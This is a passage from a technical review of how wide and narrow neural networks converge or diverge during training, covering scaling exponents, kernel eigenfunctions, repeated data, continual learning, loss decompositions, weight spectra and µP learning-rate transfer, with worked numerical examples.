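If bias and variance both add to the loss in proportion to 1/N, doubling the width N should halve the distance to the limiting loss. This prediction corresponds to β = 1 in the fits of Loss = C N^(−β) + D described in the previous section. Vyas and colleagues found that β depended on the task and differed significantly from 1, both on ImageNet after two passes and on Wikitext-103 after one. They conclude that an expansion around the infinite-width limit does not describe these networks well late in training.

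Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, show how such exponents can arise in a solvable model. The model has infinitely many fixed features, indexed by k = 1, 2, 3, …. Feature k has an eigenvalue proportional to k^(−b), which sets how fast the model learns it, and accounts for a share of the target proportional to k^(−a). A finite network has access to only N random mixtures of these features and learns one weight for each. It stands in for a lazy network whose kernel is a noisy version of the infinite-width one.

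Learning feature k takes a time of order k^b, so by time t training has learned roughly the first t^(1/b) features. While this number is well below N, the finite network keeps up with the infinite one, apart from a correction of order 1/N. But N mixtures can represent only about N directions, so the finite network eventually stops improving. The part of the target that it never learns is approximately

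Σ_{k>N} k^(−a) ∝ N^(−(a−1))

For a = 1.5, the late exponent is 0.5, and halving the remaining loss takes four times as many mixtures instead of twice as many. Simulations with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25 followed both rules, 1/N early in training and N^(−0.5) at the end. (On unusually easy tasks, where a is greater than 2b + 1, the late exponent is 2b instead of a − 1.)

The same argument gives the time at which a narrow network leaves the common curve. The network runs out of directions when t^(1/b) reaches about N, so the departure time grows as N^b. With b = 1.25, doubling N makes the departure time about 2.4 times as long. In this model, the 1/N theory is still correct at any fixed time if N is large enough, but it fails once training has lasted long enough to exhaust the network's N directions.

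The model explains why β need not be 1, but it does not predict its value for networks that learn features. Bordelon and colleagues measured the kernels of untrained ResNets on the task of classifying CIFAR-5m images as animate or inanimate. The share of the target outside the first k eigenfunctions fell only as k^(−0.15). If the features stayed fixed, the late exponent would be 0.15, and halving the remaining loss would take about 100 times as many features. Networks that learned features had considerably better scaling curves, and their kernels changed throughout training, so a theory of their exponents would have to describe how the kernels change.

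### Slower eigenfunctions in narrow networks

Vyas and colleagues looked for the cause of the bias in the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel. An eigenfunction is a pattern across the inputs, and a lazy network learns each pattern independently, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue λₖ. If yₖ is the component of the target along eigenfunction k, the squared error at time t is

L(t) = Σₖ yₖ² exp(−2λₖt)

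A narrow network could therefore learn more slowly because its eigenvalues are smaller or because more of the target lies along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues.

Researchers trained three-layer lazy networks to learn a quadratic function of points on a sphere in five dimensions, using new data at each step. Wider networks did better, even after averaging over seeds, and the loss of the averaged narrow networks matched the prediction from their average kernel. The kernels' eigenvalues hardly changed with width, but in the narrow networks more of the target lay on eigenfunctions that were learned slowly.

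An example with two eigenfunctions shows how much this can matter. Suppose the fast one has eigenvalue 1 and the slow one has eigenvalue 0.1 at every width. Suppose also that the fast one carries 90% of the target in a wide network and 80% in a narrow one, leaving 10% and 20% for the slow one.

| Time t | Loss, wide | Loss, narrow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.835 | 0.851 | 1.02 |
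| 1 | 0.204 | 0.272 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.074 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 2.00 |

The two networks nearly agree at first, because both are mainly learning the fast eigenfunction. By t = 5 they have learned it, and the narrow network has twice as much left to learn as the wide one. It reaches any given low loss about 3.5 time units later, even though its fast eigenfunction is only about 8 degrees further from the target. Averaging the predictions of many narrow networks would not remove this gap, since these losses are already those of the average kernel.

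Real tasks have many eigenfunctions with a wide range of eigenvalues, so a narrow network can keep falling behind for much longer. This fits with the larger bias on harder tasks, although Vyas and colleagues did not measure the eigenfunctions for ImageNet or Wikitext-103.

They did test the explanation on ResNets that had learned features on CIFAR-5m. They took each network's kernel at the end of training, averaged it over seeds, and calculated how quickly a lazy network with that fixed kernel would learn the task from scratch. Kernels from wider networks gave slightly faster learning. The eigenvalues were again very similar across widths, but the eigenfunctions' alignment with the task differed noticeably. Because the calculation uses only the final kernel, it does not reconstruct the actual training run, in which the kernel was changing. Strong feature learning could also reduce the misalignment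 in the small networks.

### Training on repeated data

Disagreement grows when networks are trained on the same examples many times. When Vyas and colleagues trained ResNets for many passes over a 200,000-image subset of CIFAR-5m, the training loss did not converge as width increased, and both the bias and the variance stayed above zero even at the largest widths they tried. On test images, however, both approached zero as width increased, so wide networks agreed on new images but differed on the ones they had memorized.

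The training result depends partly on how one measures disagreement. All these networks fit the training images almost perfectly, so the researchers compared their losses on a logarithmic scale. Losses of 0.001 and 0.0001 are far apart on this scale, although both networks may classify every training image correctly. The losses do fail to converge, but this need not affect the networks' predictions on new images.

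Noisy labels caused a more serious failure in a second experiment, where half of the 50,000 CIFAR-5m training images had them. A network can fit such labels only by memorizing them. The test performance of single networks differed substantially across widths and varied much more between seeds than with clean labels. During training, test error also fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

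In this experiment, some ensembles of narrower networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones. Averaging had removed most of the variance, so the wider networks' disadvantage was systematic. A plausible reason is that they fit the wrong labels more readily. Vyas and colleagues suspect that such reversals happen only when the training data repeats.

Repeating training data also matters without deliberate label noise. When Vyas and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network, on ImageNet for the usual many passes over the data, the loss curves of different widths separated sharply after about five passes, or 40,000 steps. Bordelon and colleagues trained transformers on 100 million tokens of Wikitext and on a 5-million-token subset. Wider models always had a lower loss on the larger set before any repetition, but on the subset they could overfit and end with a higher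 test loss than narrower models.

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) report the most direct contrast with the single-pass ensembles. They trained transformers repeatedly on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text, using CompleteP, a scaling rule in the µP family that also covers depth. The base model had 12 layers, a width of 768 and about 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Four base models have as many parameters as one model of twice the width, so training either option for 40 passes takes about the same compute. The ensemble's best validation loss was 0.16 nats per token lower than the wider model's, so it assigned about 17% more probability to each correct token, on a geometric average.

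Ensembles did better here because repetition increases the variance. Yang and colleagues write the expected loss of an ensemble of E models as

L = C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/E

where C_self is the average squared error of one model and C_cross is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. The difference between them is the variance. In a solvable model with fixed random features and as many parameters as training examples, C_self eventually grows as the square root of training time, while C_cross stays bounded. Suppose that C_cross is 0.20 and C_self rises from 0.24 to 0.60. The loss of a single model then rises by 0.36, but the loss of an average of four rises only from 0.21 to 0.30.

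The language models behaved similarly. Yang and colleagues trained 20 copies on 20 million tokens and found that the part of the loss that averaging could remove fell approximately as 1/E. This part was nearly constant over the first 1,000 steps, or about six and a half passes through the data, and was roughly ten times larger by the 40th pass. This is consistent with the earlier finding that one wide network beats several narrow ones, because bias dominates when data is fresh, although variance can dominate after enough repetition.

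When trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, larger models still generally reached a lower minimum validation loss than smaller ones, but they reached it sooner and then overfitted. The best stopping point fell from 21 passes for the smallest models to 6 for the largest, so comparing all sizes after the same number of passes can reverse their ranking. The main runs also used a constant learning rate and omitted weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting by shrinking the weights. Better regularization might have narrowed the gap between the wide model and the ensemble.

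### Learning one task after another

Training data can also change over time, as in continual learning, where a network trains on several tasks in sequence. The network then tends to lose accuracy on earlier tasks, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Wide networks forgot less in some previous experiments, but in others this benefit disappeared with longer training.

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) attribute the disagreement to how much the networks' features move. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, with five passes per task. They measured forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy from a task's best score, so a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25%.

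Under NTK scaling, wider networks forgot less. Under µP with full-strength feature learning, widening the network did not reduce forgetting, and the forgetting curves of the wider networks nearly coincided. This makes sense because widening a network under NTK scaling makes it lazier, and features that barely move while the network learns the second task remain usable for the first. Longer training gives features more time to move, which explains why the benefit of width disappeared in some earlier experiments.

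The researchers then varied the feature-learning strength γ₀ directly. When the network trained on all ten classes at once, greater width and stronger feature learning each reduced the error. When it trained on the tasks in sequence, the final error was lowest at γ₀ ≈ 0.1 for every width. Forgetting stayed low below that value and rose steeply above it. Part of this rise may come from the learning rate, which grew with the square of γ₀ and may have been too high at the largest values.

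Above the transition, greater width could make forgetting worse. The clearest evidence comes from a network with one hidden layer that learned two tasks, each made of the same 30 images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently, a problem small enough for Graldi and colleagues to calculate the infinite-width limit. With strong feature learning, finite networks forgot less than the limit, so widening them increased forgetting. The reverse was true with weak feature learning. The experiment was tiny and measured forgetting by training loss, but width also had a negative effect in the ResNets at high γ₀.

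In this case, the networks still agree across widths. They approach a common limit as they get wider, but that limit forgets more than the narrow networks do. Consistency across widths therefore doesn't imply that wider networks perform better. Whether they do depends on whether the infinitely wide network is good at the task.

Greater width helped again when the tasks had more in common. Graldi and colleagues divided TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into five tasks of 40 classes each. Even with strong feature learning, wider networks forgot less and had lower final error. The features changed little after the first task, probably because features that distinguish the first 40 classes also help distinguish the next 40. The researchers compare this to pretraining, in which a network first learns general features from a broad dataset.

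## Which parts of training are shared across widths

Narrow networks fall further behind wide ones as training goes on, but some properties of training stay nearly the same at every width. An early example was the sharpness, or curvature, of the loss, which Vyas and colleagues found to be similar across widths in a run of a few hundred steps. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) tracked sharpness for longer and compared it with quantities that differ more across widths as training continues.

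Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It measures how strongly the loss curves along its most sharply curved direction in weight space. Noci and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under µP and used a network of width 4,096 as a stand-in for the infinite-width limit. Over ten passes through the data, the gap in sharpness between the narrower networks and the stand-in shrank towards zero. The gap in loss grew slightly faster than t^0.6 with training time t, and the gap in the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel grew roughly as t². At these rates, training ten times as long multiplies the loss gap by at least 4 and the kernel eigenvalue gap by about 100.

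Only the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian agreed this well across widths. Smaller eigenvalues settled at lower values in narrower networks. Under NTK scaling, even the sharpness fell as width grew, because features moved less and the curvature could not adapt.

The learning rate η accounts for part of the agreement in sharpness across widths. Training often holds the sharpness near 2/η, the edge-of-stability threshold. With η = 0.7, the threshold is about 2.9 at every width, so networks can end up equally sharp even if they have little else in common. The threshold cannot explain all of the agreement, because when Noci and colleagues varied the depth instead of the width, the sharpness of deeper networks stayed further below the threshold but still followed similar curves.

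### Dividing the loss reduction among directions

The Hessian measures how the loss curves, but not which weight changes reduce it. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) divided the decrease in loss at each training step among separate directions and checked which contributions were the same at every width.

Take one weight matrix W with gradient G, and let δW be the change in W during one step. If the step is small, the loss changes by ⟨G, δW⟩, which means multiplying each entry of G by the matching entry of δW and adding up the products. The alignment matrix is

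S = ½(GᵀδW + δWᵀG)

Its eigenvalues add up to exactly ⟨G, δW⟩, so each eigenvalue is the contribution of one direction. Ghosh and colleagues sort the eigenvalues by absolute size. The sum of the first k is the top-k loss change, and the sum of the rest is the residual. Adding up each of these over all weight matrices and steps gives the top-k and residual loss changes for the whole training run.

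Suppose G has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and plain gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.1. Then δW has the rows (−0.2, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.2), and S has the rows (−0.5, −0.4) and (−0.4, −0.5). The diagonal entries of S add up to −1, so the loss falls by 1. Each input neuron accounts for half of this on the diagonal, but the eigenvalues of S are −0.9 and −0.1, so 90% of the improvement comes from the direction in which both neurons rise together. The other 10% comes from the direction in which one neuron rises and the other falls. For k = 1, the top-k loss change is therefore −0.9 and the residual is −0.1.

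This calculation assumes the loss changes linearly over each step, which works poorly for real training because the weights oscillate along steep directions. Ghosh and colleagues therefore replaced the weights at each step with a moving average over recent steps. Along this smoother path, the calculated loss was nearly identical to the true loss. The averaging did not make the final loss worse.

### A transformer at five widths

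In their main experiment, Ghosh and colleagues trained a four-layer Llama-style transformer under µP with Adam for one pass through WikiText-103. They used widths of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, tried nine learning rates at each width, and averaged over three seeds.

The top 60 directions accounted for most of the loss reduction, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width throughout training. Most of the benefit of greater width came from the residual, especially late in training. This explains how networks can share most of what they learn while their losses converge slowly. The reducible loss, the part above the estimated infinite-width value, fell with width N as about N^(−0.52), so halving it took almost four times the width.

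Sixty directions are nearly half of the directions available at width 128, but only 3% at width 2,048. The agreement is therefore most informative for the wide networks, where the top 60 could easily have missed most of the improvement.

Ghosh and colleagues also let the cutoff k vary with width and learning rate. They used an algorithm to search for cutoffs that met three conditions: a narrow network's top-k loss matched that of the width-2,048 network, the residual hardly depended on the learning rate, and the top-k loss had nearly the same best learning rate as the total loss. The cutoffs it found grew more slowly than the width. This shows that such cutoffs exist, but it is not independent evidence that the top directions determine the best learning rate, because the algorithm selected for all three conditions. The researchers call their evidence qualitative because measuring the convergence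 rates accurately would take too much computation.

Results were similar but less clean for a GPT-2-style model trained with Adam on a billion tokens of FineWeb. The cutoffs were much smaller, and the agreement broke down at small widths when the learning rate was low.

These experiments compare how much the loss improves, not which directions produce the improvement. The alignment matrix has new eigenvectors at every step, and Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether the top 60 directions of a narrow transformer match those of a wide one. Equal top-k losses therefore do not show that the two transformers learned the same features.

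### How width can change the loss but not the best learning rate

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the best learning rate depends mainly on the top directions, because the residual barely changes near that rate. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, solved a simpler model in which width can affect the loss and the best learning rate separately. They train a single hidden matrix in a linear network by full-batch gradient descent.

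Each eigenvalue λ of the data's kernel determines how quickly the network learns one pattern. In suitable units, a step multiplies the remaining error on that pattern by 1 − ηλ. If η is too large, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue overshoots, and if η is too small, the one with the smallest eigenvalue barely improves. When both patterns matter for the target and training is long, the best learning rate approaches

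η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min)

where λ_min is the smallest positive eigenvalue. Finite width shifts the eigenvalues slightly, with the following effects:

| λ_max | λ_min | Best η | Slowest error after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 67% of its previous size |
| 1.05 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 75% |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 25% |

In the second row, the shifts cancel in the sum, so the best learning rate does not change. But the squared error after ten steps is about ten times larger than in the first row. A narrow network can therefore perform much worse than a wide one even when the same learning rate is best for both.

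The third row shows that stable sharpness is not enough to keep the best learning rate the same. The largest eigenvalue is the same as in the first row, but the best learning rate is lower because the smallest eigenvalue has changed. The example is limited because the model learns from fixed random features. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) lists a proof of learning-rate transfer in general networks as an open problem.

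### Easy and hard images

Ghosh and colleagues applied the decomposition to individual images to find out what the top directions learn. They trained two-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum, at widths from 128 to 8,192. The reducible loss fell roughly as N^(−0.77), faster than for the transformer, and the first few directions produced most of the improvement.

An image's mean component index is the average rank of the directions that changed its loss, weighted by the absolute size of each change. If the first direction accounts for 80% of the change and the eleventh for 20%, the index is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. At width 128, the index averaged about 12.9 across images, compared with the 64.5 it would be if all 128 directions contributed equally.

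The lowest-scoring images were simple pictures of airplanes, which the network learned early and almost entirely through the first direction. The highest-scoring images were more complex, came from several classes, and depended noticeably on directions beyond the tenth. The network did not learn them well.

Ghosh and colleagues then listed the lowest-scoring 5% and highest-scoring 5% of images in each network, and compared the lists across widths and seeds. The lists of easy images overlapped more than the lists of hard ones, and overlap was greater between wide networks. Wide networks are therefore similar in how much they learn through the top directions and, to some extent, in which images they learn that way.

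The best learning rate was almost the same at every width for the easiest quarter of the validation images, but for the hardest 5% it fell as the width grew. A learning rate chosen on a small network could therefore work well on average but poorly on a test of mostly hard examples. The difficulty scores came from a single network of width 128. The researchers left the same analysis of language models for future work.

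### Muon spreads the improvement out

Adam and SGD can concentrate the loss reduction in a few directions because their updates are larger where the gradient is stronger. Muon's equalized updates remove most of this difference.

The two-by-two gradient from the earlier example has singular values of 3 and 1, which measure its strength in its two directions. A step of plain gradient descent is proportional to the gradient, so the two directions contribute to the loss reduction in proportion to 3² and 1², or 9 and 1. Muon sets both singular values of the update to 1, so the contributions are in proportion to 3 and 1, and the top direction's share falls from 90% to 75%. The effect is stronger when there are many weak directions. With one singular value of 10 and twenty of 1, the top direction contributes 83% of the loss reduction under gradient descent and 33% under Muon.

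When Ghosh and colleagues trained their Llama-style transformer with Muon, the top-k losses matched across widths only up to k ≈ 10, compared with about 60 for Adam. For larger k, the top directions reduced the loss less in wide networks than in narrow ones, even though the wide networks had a lower total loss. The best learning rate also shifted more with width than it did under Adam, although Muon performed better overall.

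The contrast was less clear for the GPT-2-style model. At a learning rate of 0.001, the decomposition looked like that of the Muon-trained Llama model, but at 0.012, close to the best rate, it looked more like Adam's. This may be because Muon runs still use Adam for the embedding and output layers, and those layers could dominate training at some learning rates.

Dion, a related optimizer, allows a more direct test because the user can choose how many directions to equalize. Equalizing at most 128 directions made the best learning rate much more stable across widths than equalizing half of them did. With this limit, the top-k losses also nearly matched at widths 1,024 and 2,048, whereas with Adam they had nearly matched at all widths. However, equalizing more directions gave better results in wide networks.

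These results support the idea that equalizing many directions weakens the agreement, but they do not show that networks trained with Muon learn different representations at different widths. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that a fixed k is the wrong comparison for Muon and that the number of directions should grow with width. They also did not compare the networks' feature kernels, which could match even if the loss reduction comes from many directions.

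### Learned directions in the weight matrices

We can also look for shared structure in the weight matrices after many updates. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) worked out how training changes these matrices' singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its input in different directions.

The singular values of an untrained N × N matrix whose entries have variance 1/N fill a smooth band from 0 to 2. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the shape of this band, which researchers call the bulk. If training strengthens one direction enough, that direction's singular value leaves the bulk and becomes an outlier.

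An outlier can appear even though training changes each weight very little. At N = 10,000, a typical initial weight has size 0.01, and a µP update changes it by about 0.0001. The random initial weights mostly cancel when they act on an input, but the changes from one training example do not cancel in the same way because they form the outer product of one gradient vector and one activation vector. This matrix has a singular value of about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, comparable to the width of the bulk. Under NTK scaling, each weight changes by about 0.000001, so the singular value is 0.01.

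The bulk hides a learned direction until it is strong enough. Lauditi and colleagues illustrate this with a standard example, a symmetric random matrix whose eigenvalues fill the range from −2 to 2. Adding one direction of strength γ produces an outlier at γ + 1/γ, but only if γ is greater than 1:

| Strength of the added direction | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 (edge of the bulk) |
| 1 | 2 (edge of the bulk) |
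| 1.5 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 3.33 |

This formula assumes the added direction is independent of the random matrix, but in a neural network the initial weights help determine the activations and gradients that training later adds to them. Lauditi and colleagues therefore use dynamical mean-field theory twice, first to calculate how the network trains and then to find the singular values of the trained matrix. In a µP network of infinite width, with a fixed batch size and number of steps, the bulk keeps its original shape and the outliers move along paths that do not depend on the seed. The calculation accurately predicted the outliers in tanh networks with three hidden layers.

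Convolutional networks with five residual blocks, trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps with SGD, behaved as the theory predicts. The bulk of the spectrum stayed in place while a few singular values left it, and a network of width 256 evolved much like one of width 2,048. Lauditi and colleagues were surprised that such a narrow network was already so close.

Performance hardly depends on width in the infinite-width theory, so the researchers also analysed linear networks whose width was comparable to the number of inputs and examples. Under µP, outliers appeared at similar times and grew similarly at different widths, while under NTK scaling their growth depended strongly on width. The largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel was also nearly independent of width under µP, but in the nonlinear convolutional networks of Noci and colleagues, its values at different widths diverged during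 training. Linear networks therefore seem to miss something about how finite width affects realistic networks.

Two networks could have identical singular values and still have learned different features, because a singular value measures only the strength of a direction, not what the direction represents. For example, each network could have an outlier singular value of 3, but the corresponding direction could respond to fur in one and to wheels in the other. One would have to examine which inputs activate each direction to tell the features apart.

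### Tasks with many outputs

On larger tasks, the whole distribution of singular values changed during training, rather than just a few outliers separating from a fixed bulk. Lauditi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 of width 256 on ImageNet with Adam and µP. After about 100,000 images, the test loss dropped, the bulk shifted towards lower values, and a tail grew beyond the bulk's original upper edge.

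The change was more pronounced in language models. The researchers trained six-layer GPT-style models on 4 billion tokens of C4. They varied the number of attention heads from 3 to 24 and kept the head size at 64, so the widths ranged from 192 to 1,536. After training, the spectra no longer looked like the original bulk plus a few outliers.

Lauditi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of outputs. Each output's error can push the hidden weights in its own direction. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the errors add few directions at each step. The language models choose among about 50,000 tokens, while the model with 12 heads is only 768 wide, so the errors can change a hidden matrix in every direction at once.

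To see whether anything still converges in this case, the researchers analysed a two-layer linear network in which the number of outputs C grows along with the width N and the input dimension D. After one gradient step, with unlimited data and very large width, the largest squared singular value approaches

1 + γ₀²(1 + √(D/C))²

where γ₀ is the feature-learning strength. At finite width, the value is too high by a fraction of about

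(D/N) [√(C/D) + (C/D) / (γ₀²(1 + √(C/D)))]

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but more outputs make it larger. For γ₀ = 1, the formulas give:

| Outputs per input dimension (C/D) | Limiting value | Width needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 15 D |
| 4 | 3.25 | 33 D |
| 100 | 2.21 | 191 D |

So the upper edge of the spectrum can still agree across widths when training reshapes the whole bulk, provided the networks are wide enough. Lauditi and colleagues have shown this only for a single training step in a linear network, not for full training. The result makes convergence plausible for language models but does not predict the width they would need.

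The language models' spectra may have changed because of weight decay as well as the number of outputs. The training runs used weight decay, which shrinks the initial random weights and so moves the bulk of the spectrum towards lower values, whatever the vocabulary size. Separating the two effects would require training with different vocabulary sizes or without weight decay.

The reshaped bulk is compatible with the finding that 60 directions account for most of a transformer's loss reduction. Those directions can differ from one step to the next, so thousands of steps can alter an entire matrix even if each step relies on only a few. The measurements also differ, because Ghosh and colleagues weight each change by how much it reduces the loss, while the singular values reflect every change to the weights, including those that barely affect the loss.

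## Evidence from hyperparameter transfer and from other scaling rules

Developers of large models often tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. This should work if networks of different widths approach a common limit. Inferring matching features from a learning rate that transfers is much weaker, because very different networks can have the same best learning rate.

### From a common limit to a common learning rate

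*Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced this use of µP under the name µTransfer, explains the idea with a sum of random numbers. Suppose we multiply the sum of N random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, by a constant c, chosen to give the best average value of some fixed score. The sum has a typical size of about √N, so the best c shrinks as N grows. If we write c = α/√N, the result is approximately normal with standard deviation α, whether N is 100 or 10,000, so the best α is nearly the same in both cases. If the best α is 2, the best c is 0.2 for N = 100 and 0.02 for N = 10,000.

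In a neural network, the learning rate takes the place of c, and the parametrization sets the powers of N. Let L_N(η) be the loss of a network of width N after a fixed number of steps with learning rate η. If the networks approach a common limit at every η as N grows, the curves L_N approach a fixed curve. When that curve has a single lowest point, the best learning rates of finite networks converge to the learning rate at that point. Under standard parametrization with a constant learning rate, the outputs grow without bound as width increases, and the loss curves have no such limit. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under standard parametrization, but stayed stable under µP.

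Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, turned the argument into a theorem for linear networks of any depth. Suppose the network has L trainable hidden matrices and one training example, with target y and k = |x|²/D. After one step, the output is a polynomial in η. As the width grows under µP, the initial output and all the higher powers of η vanish, which leaves

f = ηLky

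The output equals the target when η = 1/(Lk). With three trainable matrices and k = 1, the best learning rate for one step is therefore close to 1/3 at any large width. The best rate at width N differs from its infinite-width limit by an amount of order 1/√N. Under standard parametrization, the output weights are larger, so the same step changes the output far more, and the best learning rate falls to zero as the width grows.

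After more steps, the higher powers of the learning rate η matter again, but their coefficients still converge to fixed numbers as width grows. A small positive learning rate always lowers the loss at first, so the best rate cannot shrink to zero. Hayou's proof requires the limiting loss curve to have only one lowest point, and it covers full-batch gradient descent with squared error and a fixed number of steps. In Hayou's simulations, the best learning rate was also stable for ReLU networks trained with Adam.

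In one case, a matching learning rate does come with exactly matching features. In *μpscaling Small Models*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) widen a network by making k copies of every hidden neuron and dividing the copies' outgoing weights by k. Under SGD, the wide network computes the same function as the narrow one at every later step, provided that the learning rate is multiplied by k in the first layer, divided by k in the last, and left unchanged in the others. These are the µP factors. The feature kernels also match, because duplicating neurons does not change them. But the copies of each neuron always learn the same thing, so the extra width is useless until one adds noise to separate them.

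### Small proxies for large models

The two largest experiments in *Tensor Programs V* used BERT, a model that fills in masked words, and a version of GPT-3:

| Large model | Small proxy | Cost of tuning the proxy | Loss with transferred settings | Loss of the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million | about one BERT-large training run | 1.683 | 1.731 |
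| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million | 7% of the large model's training | 1.98 | 2.03 |

For BERT, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on the proxy and copied the best one to the large model. When they copied settings without µP, training diverged. For GPT-3, they copied settings from a proxy of width 256 to a model of width 4,096, which performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

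The models in the GPT-3 comparison differed in more than tuning, so better tuning may explain only part of the difference in loss. The researchers retrained the original 6.7-billion-parameter model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different form of attention from the µP model. They also had to train the µP model in 32-bit precision after frequent divergences, while the baseline used 16-bit precision. Transfer generally needed a proxy model with a width of at least about 256 and a training run of at least about 5,000 steps. The researchers did not expect it to work for settings that control overfitting, such as dropout.

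These successes provide little evidence about whether the proxy and the large model learned the same features, because µTransfer is only useful if the two models differ. In a separate test, four-layer GPT-3-style transformers kept improving as their width rose from 256 to 32,768 with all other settings fixed. A good proxy has to be wide enough that its best learning rate no longer changes with width, but if its predictions had also stopped changing, there would be no need to train the large model. *Tensor Programs V* left open why the best learning rate stops changing at a much smaller width than the predictions do. The top-k decomposition in the previous section is one proposed explanation.

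*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* points out that transfer can also be created after the fact. Suppose the best learning rate in some family of networks falls with width N as 1/√N. If we define a new setting as the learning rate times √N, its best value is the same at every width, although the networks haven't changed. A rule derived from a limit before the experiment is therefore better evidence for that limit than a rule fitted to the results.

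### Weak and fast transfer

Ghosh and colleagues distinguish weak transfer from fast transfer. Transfer is weak if the best settings converge as the width grows and the infinite-width loss clearly rises on either side of them. This says nothing about how quickly they converge. To define fast transfer, the researchers compare three quantities:

- The loss gap a is the difference between the best loss at width N and the best loss at infinite width.
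- The hyperparameter gap b is the distance between the best settings at the two widths.
- The transfer gap c is the extra loss of an infinitely wide network that uses the best settings for width N.

Near the bottom of a smooth curve, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so c is proportional to b². Transfer is fast if c becomes negligible compared with a. If a shrinks as N^(−α) and b as N^(−β), this happens when β is greater than α/2. For α = 1, leaving out constants:

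| Width | Loss gap a | Transfer gap c, slow case (β = 1/2) | Transfer gap c, fast case (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

Ghosh and colleagues proved that the same condition determines whether transfer saves computation. For example, if α = 1, only one setting needs tuning, and the computation per run grows as N², then tuning the large model directly with 10,000 times as much computation reduces the remaining excess loss about 40-fold. With the same increase, fast transfer with β = 1 reduces it 100-fold, while slow transfer with β = 1/2 does no better than direct tuning.

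Fast transfer does not require feature learning. Ghosh and colleagues proved that it occurs in random-features regression, where the hidden weights keep their initial values and only the output weights are fitted. They tuned the ridge penalty, which discourages large output weights. With D input dimensions, the loss gap is of order D/N and the transfer gap is at most of order (D/N)².

µP does not guarantee fast transfer either. In one experiment, ReLU networks with one hidden layer were trained to classify random points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a ball. The best learning rate kept increasing with width, and b shrank only about as fast as √a, which is the slow case. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that this is because approximating a ball with one hidden layer takes a huge number of neurons, so networks of practical width may not follow the infinite-width one closely. In another experiment,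 the target depended on only a few directions of the input, and the best learning rate jumped abruptly at width 8,192. Tuning at widths of up to a few thousand would not have revealed this jump, and the previous best value was clearly too far off for wider networks.

The number of training steps also matters. Sakai and Imaizumi proved that, in their linear network with one trainable matrix, transfer stays fast for longer runs as long as the number of steps T grows more slowly than √N. The best learning rate stays within about 1/√N of its limit, but the ratio c/a grows in proportion to T/√N. Language models usually train for much longer than this. If tokens per parameter, depth and batch size are fixed, the number of steps grows as N², so a model four times as wide takes 16 times as many steps, while the theorem allows less than a doubling. The proof does not cover such long runs, but transfer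 could still work in them because the condition is sufficient, not necessary.

Sakai and Imaizumi also found a case where transfer is slow even for a fixed number of steps. If all the patterns in the data are equally easy to learn, one step at the right learning rate removes all the error at infinite width. The loss gap then shrinks so quickly, as N^(−T), that it never becomes large compared with the extra loss from a slightly wrong learning rate, which shrinks at the same rate.

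### Feature learning under standard parametrization

*Tensor Programs V* argues that µP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer across width. Later work has challenged this, partly with the feature-learning limit of standard parametrization mentioned earlier. For SGD, *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* derives how the result depends on the loss function:

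| Learning rate | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to 1/N | stable, features stop moving | stable, features stop moving |
| proportional to 1/√N | diverges | stable, logits grow as √N, hidden layers learn features |
| larger | diverges | diverges |

The two losses backpropagate different error signals. With squared error, the signal is the output minus the target, so a growing output produces growing updates. With cross-entropy, the signal is the predicted probability minus the label, which stays between −1 and 1 however large the logits get.

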